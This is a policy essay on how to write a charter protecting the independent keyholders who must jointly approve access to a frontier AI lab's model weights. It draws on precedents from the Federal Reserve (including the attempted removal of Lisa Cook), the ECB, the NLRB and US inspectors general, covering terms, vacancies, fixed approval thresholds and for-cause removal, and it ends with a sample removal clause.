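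A single term doesn't prevent pressure to resign. In 2011, Italy and France tried to persuade Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, an Italian member of the European Central Bank's executive board, to step down when another Italian, Mario Draghi, became the bank's president. The outgoing president, Jean-Claude Trichet, responded that all members had eight-year mandates, the news agency MNI reported. Bini Smaghi left at the end of that year, 17 months early.

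Early exits of this kind have also disrupted the European Central Bank's staggering. The bank gave its first six board members terms of four to eight years so that their seats would open at different times. But each successor receives a fresh eight-year term, even when the predecessor left early, so the end dates have drifted together. If the six eight-year terms were evenly spaced, three seats would take at least 32 months to open, but in 2027 three will open within seven months, including the president's.

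The Federal Reserve avoids this by having a replacement serve only the rest of the predecessor's term, which keeps the end dates fixed. But this creates short terms whose holders hope to be reappointed for a full one. A keyholder charter can avoid that problem and still keep the dates fixed. If at least three years of a seven-year term remain, the replacement serves them and can't be reappointed. If less remains, the replacement is appointed at the outset for the remainder plus the next full term. Every keyholder then serves between three and ten years on a single appointment.

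### Filling an empty seat

A charter can provide for a vacant seat in four ways: the outgoing keyholder stays on, someone fills the seat temporarily, the power to appoint passes to another body after a deadline, or the seat stays empty.

The Federal Reserve uses holdover, so a president can't remove a troublesome governor by letting the term run out. But holdover also keeps a president's allies in office past their terms. Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025, and President Trump filled her seat with Stephen Miran, the chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who took office in September. The term expired in January 2026, but Miran stayed until May, when Kevin Warsh replaced him.

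If the leaders choose a keyholder's successor, they can end a holdover whenever they like, so a keyholder in holdover has the same reason to please them as one awaiting renewal. A charter should therefore limit holdover to a few months and give the choice of successor to someone else. It should also state that the protections against removal continue during holdover, and name every post that holdover covers. The Department of Justice once advised that the Federal Reserve's holdover rule kept a member on the board after their term expired but did not keep a chairman in that post after the chairman's term expired, so the president had to designate an acting chairman.

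An acting replacement is the most dangerous option, because an acting keyholder needs a key share for only a few minutes to approve a request. Presidents have filled gaps with acting inspectors general, but the law bars them from appointing acting governors to the Federal Reserve Board. The Federal Reserve Act lets a president fill a vacancy without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess, though the appointment expires at the end of the next session. A keyholder charter should contain no such exception. If the scheme needs substitutes, the body that fills a seat can name an alternate alongside the keyholder, before anyone knows which request will be in dispute.

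Without a deadline, a seat can stay empty for more than a year. In 2015, the Bipartisan Policy Center reported that two seats on the Federal Reserve Board had been vacant for 629 and 553 days. If an outside body has not filled its seat after, say, 60 days, a keyholder charter should give the appointment to another outside body. The deadline needs to be long enough for a proper search, or the first body will lose appointments through ordinary slowness.

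### The labor board's lost quorum

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections and rules on unfair labor practices, shows what can happen to a body whose seats stay empty. It has five seats and cannot decide cases without a quorum of three sitting members. Members serve five-year terms. According to the statute as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, a president can remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing.

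On 27 January 2025, President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the NLRB whose term ran until 2028. Two seats were already vacant, so her removal left only two members. The Republican chairman's term expired in August, leaving one member, according to Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength*. Wilcox challenged her removal in court but regained the seat only briefly. The Senate restored the quorum on 18 December by confirming two new members.

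Hundreds of labor board cases went undecided for nearly a year, according to *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (Wiessner, 2026). The board's regional offices kept working and its judges kept ruling, but Taft's *Agency Update* explains that an employer who lost could block enforcement until the quorum returned by appealing to the board. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the board, told the news outlet NOTUS that anyone who wanted to stall a case could do so. JD Supra's *Legal Update* describes how some states tried to take over disputes that federal law reserves for the board.

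Emptying the board also had a drawback for the president's side. Fox Rothschild's *The ‘Lost Year’ at the NLRB* points out that without a quorum the board couldn't overturn the decisions it had made under Biden, so employers still had to follow them.

If the weights stay locked unless k keyholders approve, lab leaders gain no new access by emptying the keyholders' seats. But if the keyholders have already granted a permission that lasts until they revoke it, emptying the seats makes that permission permanent. Permissions should therefore expire on a fixed date unless k keyholders renew them. Emptying the seats also blocks any power that requires the keyholders to act, such as ordering an inspection, so a charter should let another body use these powers when too few keyholders remain.

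The NLRB also has no fixed threshold for ordinary cases, which two members can decide when three are in office. By tradition, however, overruling a precedent takes three votes, and Wiessner reports that both new Republican members had promised the Senate to respect this. They had a 2–1 majority from December 2025 but lacked the third vote until the Senate confirmed another Republican in August 2026. The fixed number, though only a custom, thus protected older decisions for eight months after the quorum was restored.

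### Keeping the threshold fixed

An empty seat should never lower k, the number of keyholder approvals required, however the seat became empty. Suppose approval instead took only a majority of the keyholders in office, and r of them refused while a approved. The leaders would win once r − a + 1 of the refusers' seats were empty. They wouldn't need to dismiss anyone, because resignations and slow appointments also leave seats empty, and both are common.

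If k is fixed, vacancies can lock out legitimate use. The Congressional Research Service's daily record of Federal Reserve Board vacancies from August 1979 to May 2026 gives an idea of how often this could happen. The board had all seven governors only 41% of the time, and it had three for 225 days in 2018. The table shows how much of the time a keyholder scheme with the same vacancies would have been locked, even if every remaining keyholder wanted to approve.

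| Threshold | Vacancies that lock the model | Share of the time locked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 5% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 38% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 59% |

A charter with deadlines and alternates should do much better at filling vacancies than presidents and the Senate have. Even so, the jump between 5 of 7 and 6 of 7 is a strong reason to keep the threshold at five or lower. Vacancies also make a scheme stricter even when enough keyholders remain to meet the threshold. With two seats empty, two refusals can block a 4-of-7 scheme, instead of the four needed when every seat is filled.

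A lost key share can do permanent damage. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a body of professional cryptographers, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee lost his, and the association had to void the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had treated collusion between trustees as a much greater risk than locking itself out. It reran the election and, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), changed to a two-of-three scheme. Retraining a frontier model would cost a company more than rerunning that election cost the association. Resharing needs k working shares, so the keyholders must replace lost shares while at least k survive.

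Some lock-outs would cause harm, for example if a company needed to move a model to new machines after a data centre failed, or retrain it to correct a dangerous flaw. An emergency exception that leaders could trigger themselves would in effect lower k, though they will cite such cases to argue for one. It is safer to let ordinary operation continue under permissions that outlast a normal vacancy. If permissions last 90 days and another body takes over an appointment after 60, a single departure need not interrupt the service. Leaders could misuse a permission until it expired, so it should cover only approved machines and uses, and never copying or retraining.

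With those provisions, a fixed k seems worth the risk of a temporary lock-out in a 4-of-7 or 5-of-7 scheme. Filling the vacant seat ends a lock-out, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights once the leaders have made one. The risk also gives the leaders a reason to want vacancies filled quickly, even by people they would not have chosen.

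## Stating the grounds for removal and who judges them

A keyholder with a single seven-year term can still lose the seat early if the lab's leaders find a reason for dismissal. How much a for-cause rule protects a keyholder depends on what counts as cause, who decides whether it exists, and whether the keyholder stays in office during the dispute. President Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve Board, which began in August 2025, has tested all three.

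### Three ways to word the grounds

The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor "for cause" but doesn't define cause. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts both sides' readings in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The government took "cause" to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook's lawyers took it to mean only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Both agreed that a president can't remove a governor over a policy disagreement. Even the broader reading therefore forbids openly dismissing a governor for a vote, but the danger is that a president will cite some other reason.

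Congress has more often listed the grounds, usually as inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office, as it did for the Federal Trade Commission. Each of these concerns how an official does the job, so a private act from before the appointment would be hard to fit under any of them. Still, the Supreme Court remarked in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that such terms are broad enough to support removal for any number of actual or perceived transgressions. A keyholder charter should omit "inefficiency", because lab leaders could apply it to anyone who takes a month to decide a request or refuses four in a row.

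Under the statute of the European Central Bank (ECB), a national central bank governor can be dismissed for misconduct only if it is "serious". The statute doesn't define serious misconduct, but it lets the Court of Justice of the European Union judge disputed dismissals. Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can bring a challenge within two months, so the governor's colleagues on the council can contest a dismissal even if the governor is too frightened or too tired to do so. A keyholder charter should give the other keyholders the same right.

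### Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter on social media accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. The allegation concerned two loans from 2021, the year before she joined the board. According to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent, Cook borrowed $203,000 to buy a property in Michigan and, two weeks later, $540,000 for one in Georgia, and stated in each agreement that the property would be her principal residence for a year. Lenders often charge less for loans on a principal residence. Cook denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor has charged her.

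Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump called on Cook to resign. Two days later he told reporters that he would fire her if she didn't. On 25 August he published a letter removing her immediately for "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct" or, at a minimum, gross negligence. He posted this letter online too and did not send it to her directly, according to *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

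Cook sued three days later. On 9 September a district court issued a preliminary injunction, which kept her in office while the case continued. The judge thought she would probably win on her arguments that "cause" covered only conduct in office and that the Constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing before dismissal. An appeals court left the injunction in place. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, and on 29 June 2026 the court refused by five votes to four.

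### What the majority held

Because the case was at an early stage, the justices had to decide only whether the government was likely to win. Roberts, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson, still settled several points that a charter must also address.

The government argued that courts could not review a president's finding of cause, but conceded that they could intervene if a president gave no cause. Roberts replied that a court can't tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what "cause" means. Apart from impeachment, only the president can choose to remove a governor, but courts can decide whether the reason is legally sufficient.

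The majority called for "a substantial threshold" for cause, rejecting the definitions both sides offered. Meeting it depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Roberts drew on an 1879 New York case for the central question of whether the reason given really implies that the official is unfit or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Without such a limit, he wrote, any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. If keyholders lacked this protection, lab leaders could influence them in the same way without dismissing any of them.

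The majority decided the application only on the ground that Cook had received no proper chance to respond. Supreme Court decisions of 1901 and 1903 had established that an official with a fixed term and protection against removal must have notice and a hearing before removal. The hearing can be modest, and an exchange of documents may be enough. But Trump had to give Cook some explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for replying. A post telling her to resign, with a link to a news article, provided none of these, so the removal was void from the start.

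The justices also held that courts may keep a governor in office during the litigation if the governor meets the normal test for an injunction. The government had argued that a court could at most award back pay later. Roberts pointed out that this would let a president remove a governor without substantial cause for as long as the lawsuit lasted. Staying in office during a lawsuit matters even more for keyholders, because a lawsuit takes months and an obedient successor could approve copying the weights on the first day.

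The same majority found the protection for Federal Reserve governors constitutional, although the court struck down similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission the same day in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts relied throughout on the common law of public office and the history of American central banking, neither of which would help a keyholder at a private company. A charter should therefore spell out the rights that Cook gained through the court's interpretation.

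### The dissents and what remains open

Thomas would have let the removal stand on almost every point. He read "for cause" as the weakest protection Congress could give, satisfied by any reason connected with an official's conduct or fitness, and he thought the alleged fraud would have gotten a loan officer fired. He argued that the Federal Reserve Act doesn't mention a hearing, while other laws of the period expressly required one. He also thought that courts had no power to reinstate a dismissed executive officer, and that the Constitution lets the president remove such officers at will.

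Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to how much the majority had decided. He would have issued a short ruling the previous autumn rejecting the district court's two grounds. In his view, conduct before taking office can be cause for removal, and a public office is not property protected by the due process clause. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the constitutional question lay outside the case and saw "serious tension" between the majority's answer and the *Slaughter* ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

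All four dissenters would have let Trump remove Cook while the case continued, so a single vote decided whether a statute that does not mention hearings requires one. A charter can avoid this uncertainty by stating in one sentence whether removal requires a hearing.

The majority did not decide whether the mortgage allegations amount to cause, the most important question for Cook. It had no findings of fact, and the mortgage documents were not in the court record. It also did not fully define cause. It rejected Cook's narrow definition, which left open the possibility that private conduct from before an appointment could sometimes justify removal. It noted that Trump could try again if he followed the proper steps. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* concluded that presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully than Trump did.

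### The second attempt

Trump tried again within six weeks. In early August 2026, the White House wrote to Cook that he was considering removing her for gross negligence and gave her three weeks to respond, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026). In the letter, the White House cited the June ruling and argued that her conduct made her untrustworthy as a governor even if it was not a crime. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the allegations baseless and the new attempt a pretext.

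In October Trump set up a committee of inquiry. His memo stated that Cook "shall" attend a hearing at the White House in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). The hearing was later moved to December. Trump has chosen all three committee members for senior posts. Kevin Hassett is his economic adviser, Andrea Lucas runs the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws, and Keith Sonderling is his choice for labor secretary. Cook's lawyers described the committee as "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026).

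On 17 November Lowell released a letter saying Cook would not take part in the December hearing. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that administration officials had threatened to go ahead without her and draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. Almost fifteen months after the first letter, Cook was still a governor, and no court had decided whether there was cause to remove her.

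The right to a hearing has given Cook more time, and it requires the White House to state a case that a court can later examine. But she has no impartial judge, because the Supreme Court didn't require one. The committee will recommend whether there is cause, and Trump, who has wanted her out since 2025, will decide. If a charter promised a keyholder only "notice and a hearing", a chief executive could appoint three subordinates as the tribunal.

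### The suspension of Latvia's central bank governor

Europe's "serious misconduct" test came before the Court of Justice in a case about a suspension. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery. The bureau soon released him but barred him from carrying out his duties, which also kept him off the ECB's Governing Council, the body that sets interest rates for the euro area. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both sued.

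Latvia argued that a temporary ban during a criminal investigation was not a dismissal and that the court had no power over it. In February 2019 the judges ruled that the ban did count as a dismissal. If governments could suspend governors without having to justify it, they could use suspension to pressure them, and the limits on dismissal would give governors very little protection.

The judges then asked whether there were sufficient indications that Rimšēvičs had committed serious misconduct. That standard requires more than an official accusation but less than proof of guilt, which they left to the Latvian criminal courts. They found nothing in the documents Latvia sent after the hearing to substantiate the charge, so they annulled the ban.

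By then Rimšēvičs had been out of his office for a year. In July 2018 the Court of Justice had at least ordered Latvia to let him name his own alternate on the Governing Council, which prevented the government from filling the gap with its own choice. Cook had her injunction fifteen days after Trump's letter.

In 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to prison. The conviction doesn't undermine the 2019 ruling, since Latvia could have submitted evidence and did not. It does show that a court that demands evidence early may return a corrupt official to office while investigators are still building their case. A keyholder scheme can tolerate that risk more easily than a central bank can, since one corrupt keyholder among seven cannot unlock anything alone.

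### Accusations as a means of pressure

An accusation can be true and still be a pretext. Cook has said Trump used the mortgage documents as a "manufactured pretext" because she would not yield to political pressure over interest rates. Trump was publicly demanding lower rates at the time, and he called for her resignation before anyone had heard her side. But the two mortgage agreements seem hard to reconcile, and Thomas observed that Cook had offered no evidence that the allegations were false. A court could find both that she made a false statement and that Trump would have ignored the same statement from a governor who voted his way.

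Lab leaders would have an advantage that ordinary disciplinary bodies lack, because they could choose whom to investigate after seeing who refused. Suppose that a determined investigator could find some plausible ground for dismissal in one person's past in five. If four keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme refuse a request, the chance of finding something on at least one of them is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

When the other three approve, one replacement may be all the leaders need. If a stricter rule left only one person in fifty exposed, the chance would fall to about 8%. (Both rates are illustrations, and the calculation treats the four people as independent.)

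The Supreme Court's test of seriousness and connection to the job makes a rule stricter in this sense. The seriousness requirement rules out removal for an unpaid parking fine or a careless expense claim, and the connection requirement rules out removal for most of what a person does in private life. Timing is also useful evidence. If the company had known about the conduct for years and raised it only after a refusal, a judge should ask why.

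But the connection test is easy to argue around. In his first letter, Trump linked the mortgages to Cook's work by citing her integrity and her competence as a financial regulator, and an appeals court judge who sided with the government found that link plain. A chief executive could as easily argue that anyone who has filled in a form dishonestly can't be trusted with a key share. A charter can reduce this risk by listing specific acts that involve the key share or the keyholder's decisions, and by leaving out general words such as "integrity" and "confidence".

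Even when the grounds for removal are narrow, an accusation may pressure a keyholder into resigning before anyone has ruled on it. Within five days of Pulte's post, Cook had faced a public accusation, a demand to resign and a threat of dismissal. She fought, but a part-time keyholder with a university job and no money for lawyers might not. The company should have to send any complaint privately to whoever judges it, and its officers should be barred from calling for a resignation until the complaint is decided. The company should also pay for the keyholder's defence. A resignation should take effect only after a delay, during which the keyholder can withdraw it.

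None of these measures would stop investors, staff or anonymous accounts from attacking a keyholder. The best response to such attacks is to have an outside body choose the successor, so that attackers gain less by forcing a resignation.

### Choosing the judge

If the appointer decides on removal, as the president does at the Federal Reserve, a for-cause rule protects keyholders only as far as the reviewing court enforces it. When several bodies appoint keyholders, some will also judge their own appointees less fairly than others. A university may judge its keyholder fairly, but lab leaders are unlikely to find cause against theirs, even one who sells approvals. Removal by the appointer therefore best protects keyholders who do what their appointer wants.

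A court is the most independent judge, and the ECB's statute uses one to decide removals from its six-member executive board. National leaders appoint the members but can't dismiss them. Only the Court of Justice can compulsorily retire a member, and only if the Governing Council or the executive board asks it to. Different bodies therefore appoint, accuse and judge. The drawbacks of a court are delay and cost. The Supreme Court settled whether Cook could stay in office during the litigation ten months after Trump's letter, and the question of cause was still open.

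A private company can't give a public court new powers, but it can agree in advance to be bound by an outside panel, as businesses do in arbitration agreements. A panel can rule within weeks and can include someone who understands key shares. Its independence depends on who picks its members and when. If the company appoints the panel after a dispute begins, the keyholder will face something like the White House committee. Three outside bodies should each name one member for a fixed term before any complaint exists, and the lab's leaders should not name any members.

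The charter could instead require a supermajority. The inspector general of the US Postal Service can be removed only for cause and only if at least seven of the nine presidentially appointed governors agree in writing. Those governors also appoint the inspector general, but no single governor can remove them alone. Because the threshold stays at seven even when seats are empty, a board with three vacancies can't remove the inspector general at all.

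The other keyholders could vote on removal, since they know whether a colleague answers messages and looks after the key share. But they may be rivals or friends of the accused, and some may be allies of the leaders. If k keyholders are needed to unlock the weights, removal should take at least k votes, because a group that large can already unlock the weights without removing anyone. If removal took fewer votes, leaders without enough allies to unlock the weights could use the allies they had to vote out keyholders who refused to help.

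Suspension needs a different voting threshold. If nobody acts for a suspended keyholder and k stays the same, suspending a refuser brings the leaders no closer to unlocking the weights. But people who want the model locked could misuse suspension. Suppose four keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme approve a request and three refuse. If three votes were enough to suspend someone, the refusers could suspend one approver and leave the other three short of the four approvals needed. Suspension should therefore require at least n − k + 1 votes, since a group of that size can already block any request.

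| Threshold | Votes to suspend, at least | Votes to remove, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 6 |

If removing a keyholder took as many votes as the key scheme's threshold, and the accused couldn't vote, one friend could block any removal in a 6-of-7 scheme, and no removal could ever pass in a 7-of-7 scheme. An outside panel therefore seems the better judge of removal, especially since the keyholders who know the accused best are poorly placed to weigh evidence against them. The other keyholders are well suited to deciding on suspension, because a stolen key share needs a response within hours.

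### A sample clause for keyholders

The following wording is for a 4-of-7 scheme. The periods are suggestions.

1. **Grounds.** The panel may remove a keyholder only if all three members find, on clear and convincing evidence, that the keyholder:
   - (a) gave someone else the use of the key share, or lost control of it through gross carelessness;
   - (b) is unable to do the job and will probably remain so for more than 90 days;
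   - (c) took, sought or agreed to take a benefit for approving or refusing a request; or
   - (d) failed, without good reason, to answer three requests within twelve months, having had at least seven days to answer each.
2. **Refusals.** Refusing a request is never cause, whatever the reasons and however often the keyholder refuses. A refusal counts as an answer under 1(d). The panel may consider a refusal only as part of the evidence that someone paid for it.
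3. **Earlier and private conduct.** Conduct before the appointment, or unconnected with the key share or a request, is not cause.
4. **Charge and hearing.** Anyone who seeks a removal must send the panel and the keyholder a written charge with the evidence for it. The keyholder has at least 21 days to reply and may call witnesses. The company pays for a lawyer of the keyholder's choice.
5. **Staying in office.** The keyholder keeps the seat and the key share until the panel rules and any court challenge ends, unless clause 6 applies.
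6. **Emergency suspension.** Four other keyholders may suspend a keyholder for up to 14 days if they have specific evidence of a ground under 1(a) or 1(c), or evidence that someone has stolen the key share. They must send the evidence to the panel within 24 hours, and the panel may end the suspension at any time. Nobody may act for the suspended keyholder, and unlocking the weights still takes four approvals. The keyholders may not suspend anyone twice on the same facts.
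7. **Resignation.** A resignation takes effect after 30 days, and the keyholder may withdraw it before then. The company's officers and directors may not ask for one.

The clause treats a compromised key as cause for removal only when the keyholder is at fault. If any theft were sufficient cause, the leaders could arrange one to remove a keyholder, especially if their own staff maintained the devices. A keyholder whose share is stolen through no fault of their own should get a new share and keep the seat. The old share must stop working at once, so the keyholder should also be able to disable it without waiting for a vote.

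Ground (d) is the easiest to abuse. Leaders could send dozens of requests over a holiday and count the unanswered ones against the keyholder, so the clause allows seven days for each answer and excuses a missed answer for good reason. A charter could also limit how many requests count in any month. Ground (b) needs a doctor chosen by the panel, because an employer's doctor might find a difficult keyholder unfit.

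Clause 3 will sometimes protect people who should not hold a key share. For example, a keyholder who committed fraud ten years ago and concealed it would keep the seat. Checks before the appointment are the place to catch this. A drafter who cannot accept that result could add a ground for removal that covers deliberately lying in answer to a specific question during those checks. Any wider ground would allow the same kind of dispute as the one over Cook's mortgages.

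Clause 5 also carries a risk, because a keyholder the panel has found corrupt could keep a working key share throughout an appeal. A charter could let the panel bar such a keyholder from approving requests until the appeal ends. This wouldn't help leaders trying to collect four approvals, because the barred keyholder's seat could not supply one and the outside body wouldn't name a successor until the courts had finished.

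## Requiring notice and reasons: the record of US inspectors general

A company may refuse any clause that limits its grounds for dismissing a keyholder. A notice-and-reasons rule is less restrictive, since the company's leaders could still dismiss anyone after telling an outside body why. Congress has protected inspectors general in roughly this way since 1978 and has tightened the rule twice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed inspectors general without following the rule, and they did not get their jobs back.

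### From the 1978 Act to the 30-day notice

The Inspector General Act of 1978 let the president remove an inspector general at any time but required the president to tell both houses of Congress the reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020) recounts that the Department of Justice objected to this requirement in an early House bill, calling it an improper restriction on the president's power to remove officials. The House replaced it with a requirement that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, investigate every removal. The Senate restored the original requirement, and the House accepted it.

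The Senate committee wrote that it was not requiring "cause", but it expected some justification beyond wanting to remove an inspector whose work "embarrasses the executive". That expectation did not bind a president because it appeared only in the committee's report, not in the Act.

Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on 20 January 1981, the day he took office. Senior members of both parties on the responsible House committee warned that this could politicise the job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). The dispute eased after Reagan renominated five of them. The committee's chairman, L. H. Fountain, said the removals had disrupted the inspectors' offices, but that it was far more damaging for people to see inspectors as political appointees who leave with each administration.

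New presidents then left inspectors general in place for more than forty years. George H. W. Bush asked for all their resignations in 1989 but backed down after protests. The law had not changed since Reagan's removals, so the restraint came from custom and from the opposition a president could expect in Congress. Keyholders under a new scheme would not have an established custom to protect them.

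In 2008 Congress required presidents to send it their reasons in writing at least 30 days before removing an inspector general, so that members would have time to object. *How to Legally—and Illegally—Fire Inspectors General* (Butash, 2020) explains that the House had voted to allow removal only for cause, but the Senate dropped this because inspectors general disagreed about it. One worry was that such strong protection would isolate an inspector general from the agency. This objection is weaker for keyholders, who need enough information to judge a request but don't have to work inside the company every day.

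Within a year of the rule change, on 11 June 2009, President Barack Obama notified Congress that he was removing Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of a federal agency for volunteering and community service. He wrote only that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin, although the White House gave detailed reasons within a week. Walpin had to go on leave immediately and could not return to his office. He sued, arguing that the explanation was inadequate and that the leave made the 30 days' notice meaningless.

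An appeals court rejected both of Walpin's arguments. It held that the letter met the Act's minimal requirement, and that the Act only delayed an inspector's removal and gave no right to keep working in the meantime. The ruling was narrow because Walpin had asked for a type of order that courts grant only when an official has violated a clear duty. Even so, later presidents could conclude that a one-sentence explanation and immediate leave would survive a challenge.

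### The five cases of April and May 2020

In 2020, Trump moved to replace five inspectors general within six weeks. The Senate had confirmed two of them, Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick, so Trump had to notify Congress before removing them. The other three were acting inspectors general, whom he could replace without giving notice or a reason.

Atkinson was the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and Trump himself had nominated him. In 2019 he alerted Congress to a whistleblower's complaint, which he considered credible, about Trump's efforts to have Ukraine investigate his political rivals. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. On 3 April 2020 Trump wrote to Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Atkinson. He told reporters that Atkinson was a "disgrace to IGs", according to PolitiFact (McCarthy 2020).

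Trump immediately put Atkinson on leave and replaced him with Thomas Monheim, the general counsel of an intelligence agency (Goldsmith and Miller-Gootnick, 2020, *Legal Issues Implicated By Trump’s Firing of the State Department Inspector General*). Five days after the letter, senators from both parties wrote that a loss of confidence alone did not satisfy the law. Atkinson's removal still took effect when the 30-day notice period ended.

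Linick had been the State Department's inspector general since 2013. News outlets reported that he was investigating whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had made an employee run personal errands, and how Pompeo had bypassed Congress to send billions of dollars' worth of arms to Saudi Arabia. On 15 May Trump sent Congress a letter about Linick that matched the one about Atkinson. Three days later he told reporters that he didn't know Linick and had acted at Pompeo's request, which the letter had not mentioned.

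Linick probably went on leave immediately too. A State Department spokesperson announced that Stephen Akard, who ran the department's Office of Foreign Missions, "will now lead" the inspector general's office. Goldsmith and Miller-Gootnick pointed out a legal problem with this. The inspectors' law required Linick to remain in office for 30 days, and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, the general law on temporary appointments, allowed Akard to step in only if Linick had died, resigned or become unable to do the job. The administration therefore had to argue that Linick was still in office but "unable" to serve because it had sent him home. Goldsmith and Miller-Gootnick found no court ruling on whether forced leave counts as being unable to serve.

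The three acting inspectors general had even less protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the vacancies law does not appear to expressly prohibit a president from replacing one acting official with another.

- **Glenn Fine** had led the Defense Department's office since before Trump first became president. The inspectors general's council had just made him chair of the committee overseeing about $2 trillion in pandemic relief. Within four days of Atkinson's dismissal, Trump gave the acting post to Sean O'Donnell, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency. Fine went back to being deputy, which also made him ineligible to chair the committee.
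- **Christi Grimm** was acting inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services. In April her office published a survey of more than 300 hospitals, which reported shortages of tests, protective equipment and staff. Trump called it "just wrong" and a "fake dossier". On 1 May he announced a nominee for the permanent post.
- **Mitch Behm** had been acting inspector general at the Transportation Department since February. He had inherited a review of whether Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had favoured Kentucky, the state that her husband, Mitch McConnell, represented in the Senate. On 15 May Trump replaced him with Howard Elliot, who also continued to run an agency within the department and therefore still reported to Chao.

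Grimm's case differs from the other two because Trump used an ordinary nomination, which requires the Senate's consent. McCarthy counts her among the five whom Trump moved to oust and reports that she returned to her job as principal deputy. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Proposals Related to the Removal of Inspectors General* (December 2020) counted only two replacements of acting inspectors. Grimm later became the department's confirmed inspector general and was among those Trump dismissed in 2025.

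These events don't prove that Trump was retaliating in every case. Fine had barely started his new role, and Behm had inherited the review of Chao from his predecessor. But Congress had required reasons so that it could judge a president's motive, and neither letter gave it any basis for doing so. Goldsmith and Miller-Gootnick thought Linick's firing was almost certainly lawful, but left open whether Pompeo's part in it broke a separate law against obstructing the inspector's investigations.

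Fine's case also shows a risk in eligibility rules. Trump had not appointed Fine to the relief committee, but he controlled the job that qualified Fine to sit on it. If a charter required a keyholder to hold another position, such as a seat on the company's safety committee, lab leaders could remove the keyholder by ending that position. The qualifications should apply only on the day of appointment, or depend only on jobs the leaders can't take away.

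### The 2022 reform

In 2019 and 2020, members of Congress introduced at least nine distinct proposals on removing inspectors general. Several would have allowed removal only for cause, and two of those would also have set renewable seven-year terms. Under one proposal, a dismissed inspector general could have challenged the removal in court, as could the inspector general's staff and certain people the agency harmed after the removal.

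Congress settled on a milder law, the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022. It still lets a president remove an inspector general for any reason, but it addresses each of the methods used in 2020.

| Method used in 2020 | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Giving "lost confidence" as the only reason | The president must give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" |
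| Imposing leave as soon as notice is given | Leave usually needs 15 days' notice to Congress. The president can't impose it during the 30 days before a removal without finding that the inspector may be a threat to employees or the government's interests |
| Bringing in an acting inspector from elsewhere in government | The office's "first assistant" takes over. The president may choose someone else only from among confirmed inspectors general and senior staff of inspectors' offices |
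| Replacing an acting inspector without explanation | The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive rationale |
| Disrupting investigations by changing the person in charge | The acting inspector must report to Congress within 15 days on the office's work at the time of the removal |

The restriction on replacements would have excluded Akard and Elliot, who came from outside the inspectors' offices. But Trump could still have replaced Fine with O'Donnell after 30 days' notice, because O'Donnell was a confirmed inspector general at another agency. The exception for leave is also broad, because the president decides whether an inspector threatens the government's interests.

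President Biden followed the new procedure in 2024 when he removed Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. He told Congress about a misconduct investigation involving Dickman and gave more detail than earlier presidents had. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and longtime defender of inspectors general, still found the explanation inadequate. Biden also gave notice that year before replacing the acting inspector at the Commerce Department with a senior official from another inspector's office. The 2022 reform could therefore get more information from a president willing to follow it, but it did not specify what would happen if a president ignored it.

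### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office emailed about 17 inspectors general to dismiss them. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports that the emails cited "changing priorities" and that the dismissals took effect immediately. Trump had given Congress no notice. Hannibal Ware, who chaired the inspectors general's council and was among those dismissed, replied that the emails were not legally sufficient.

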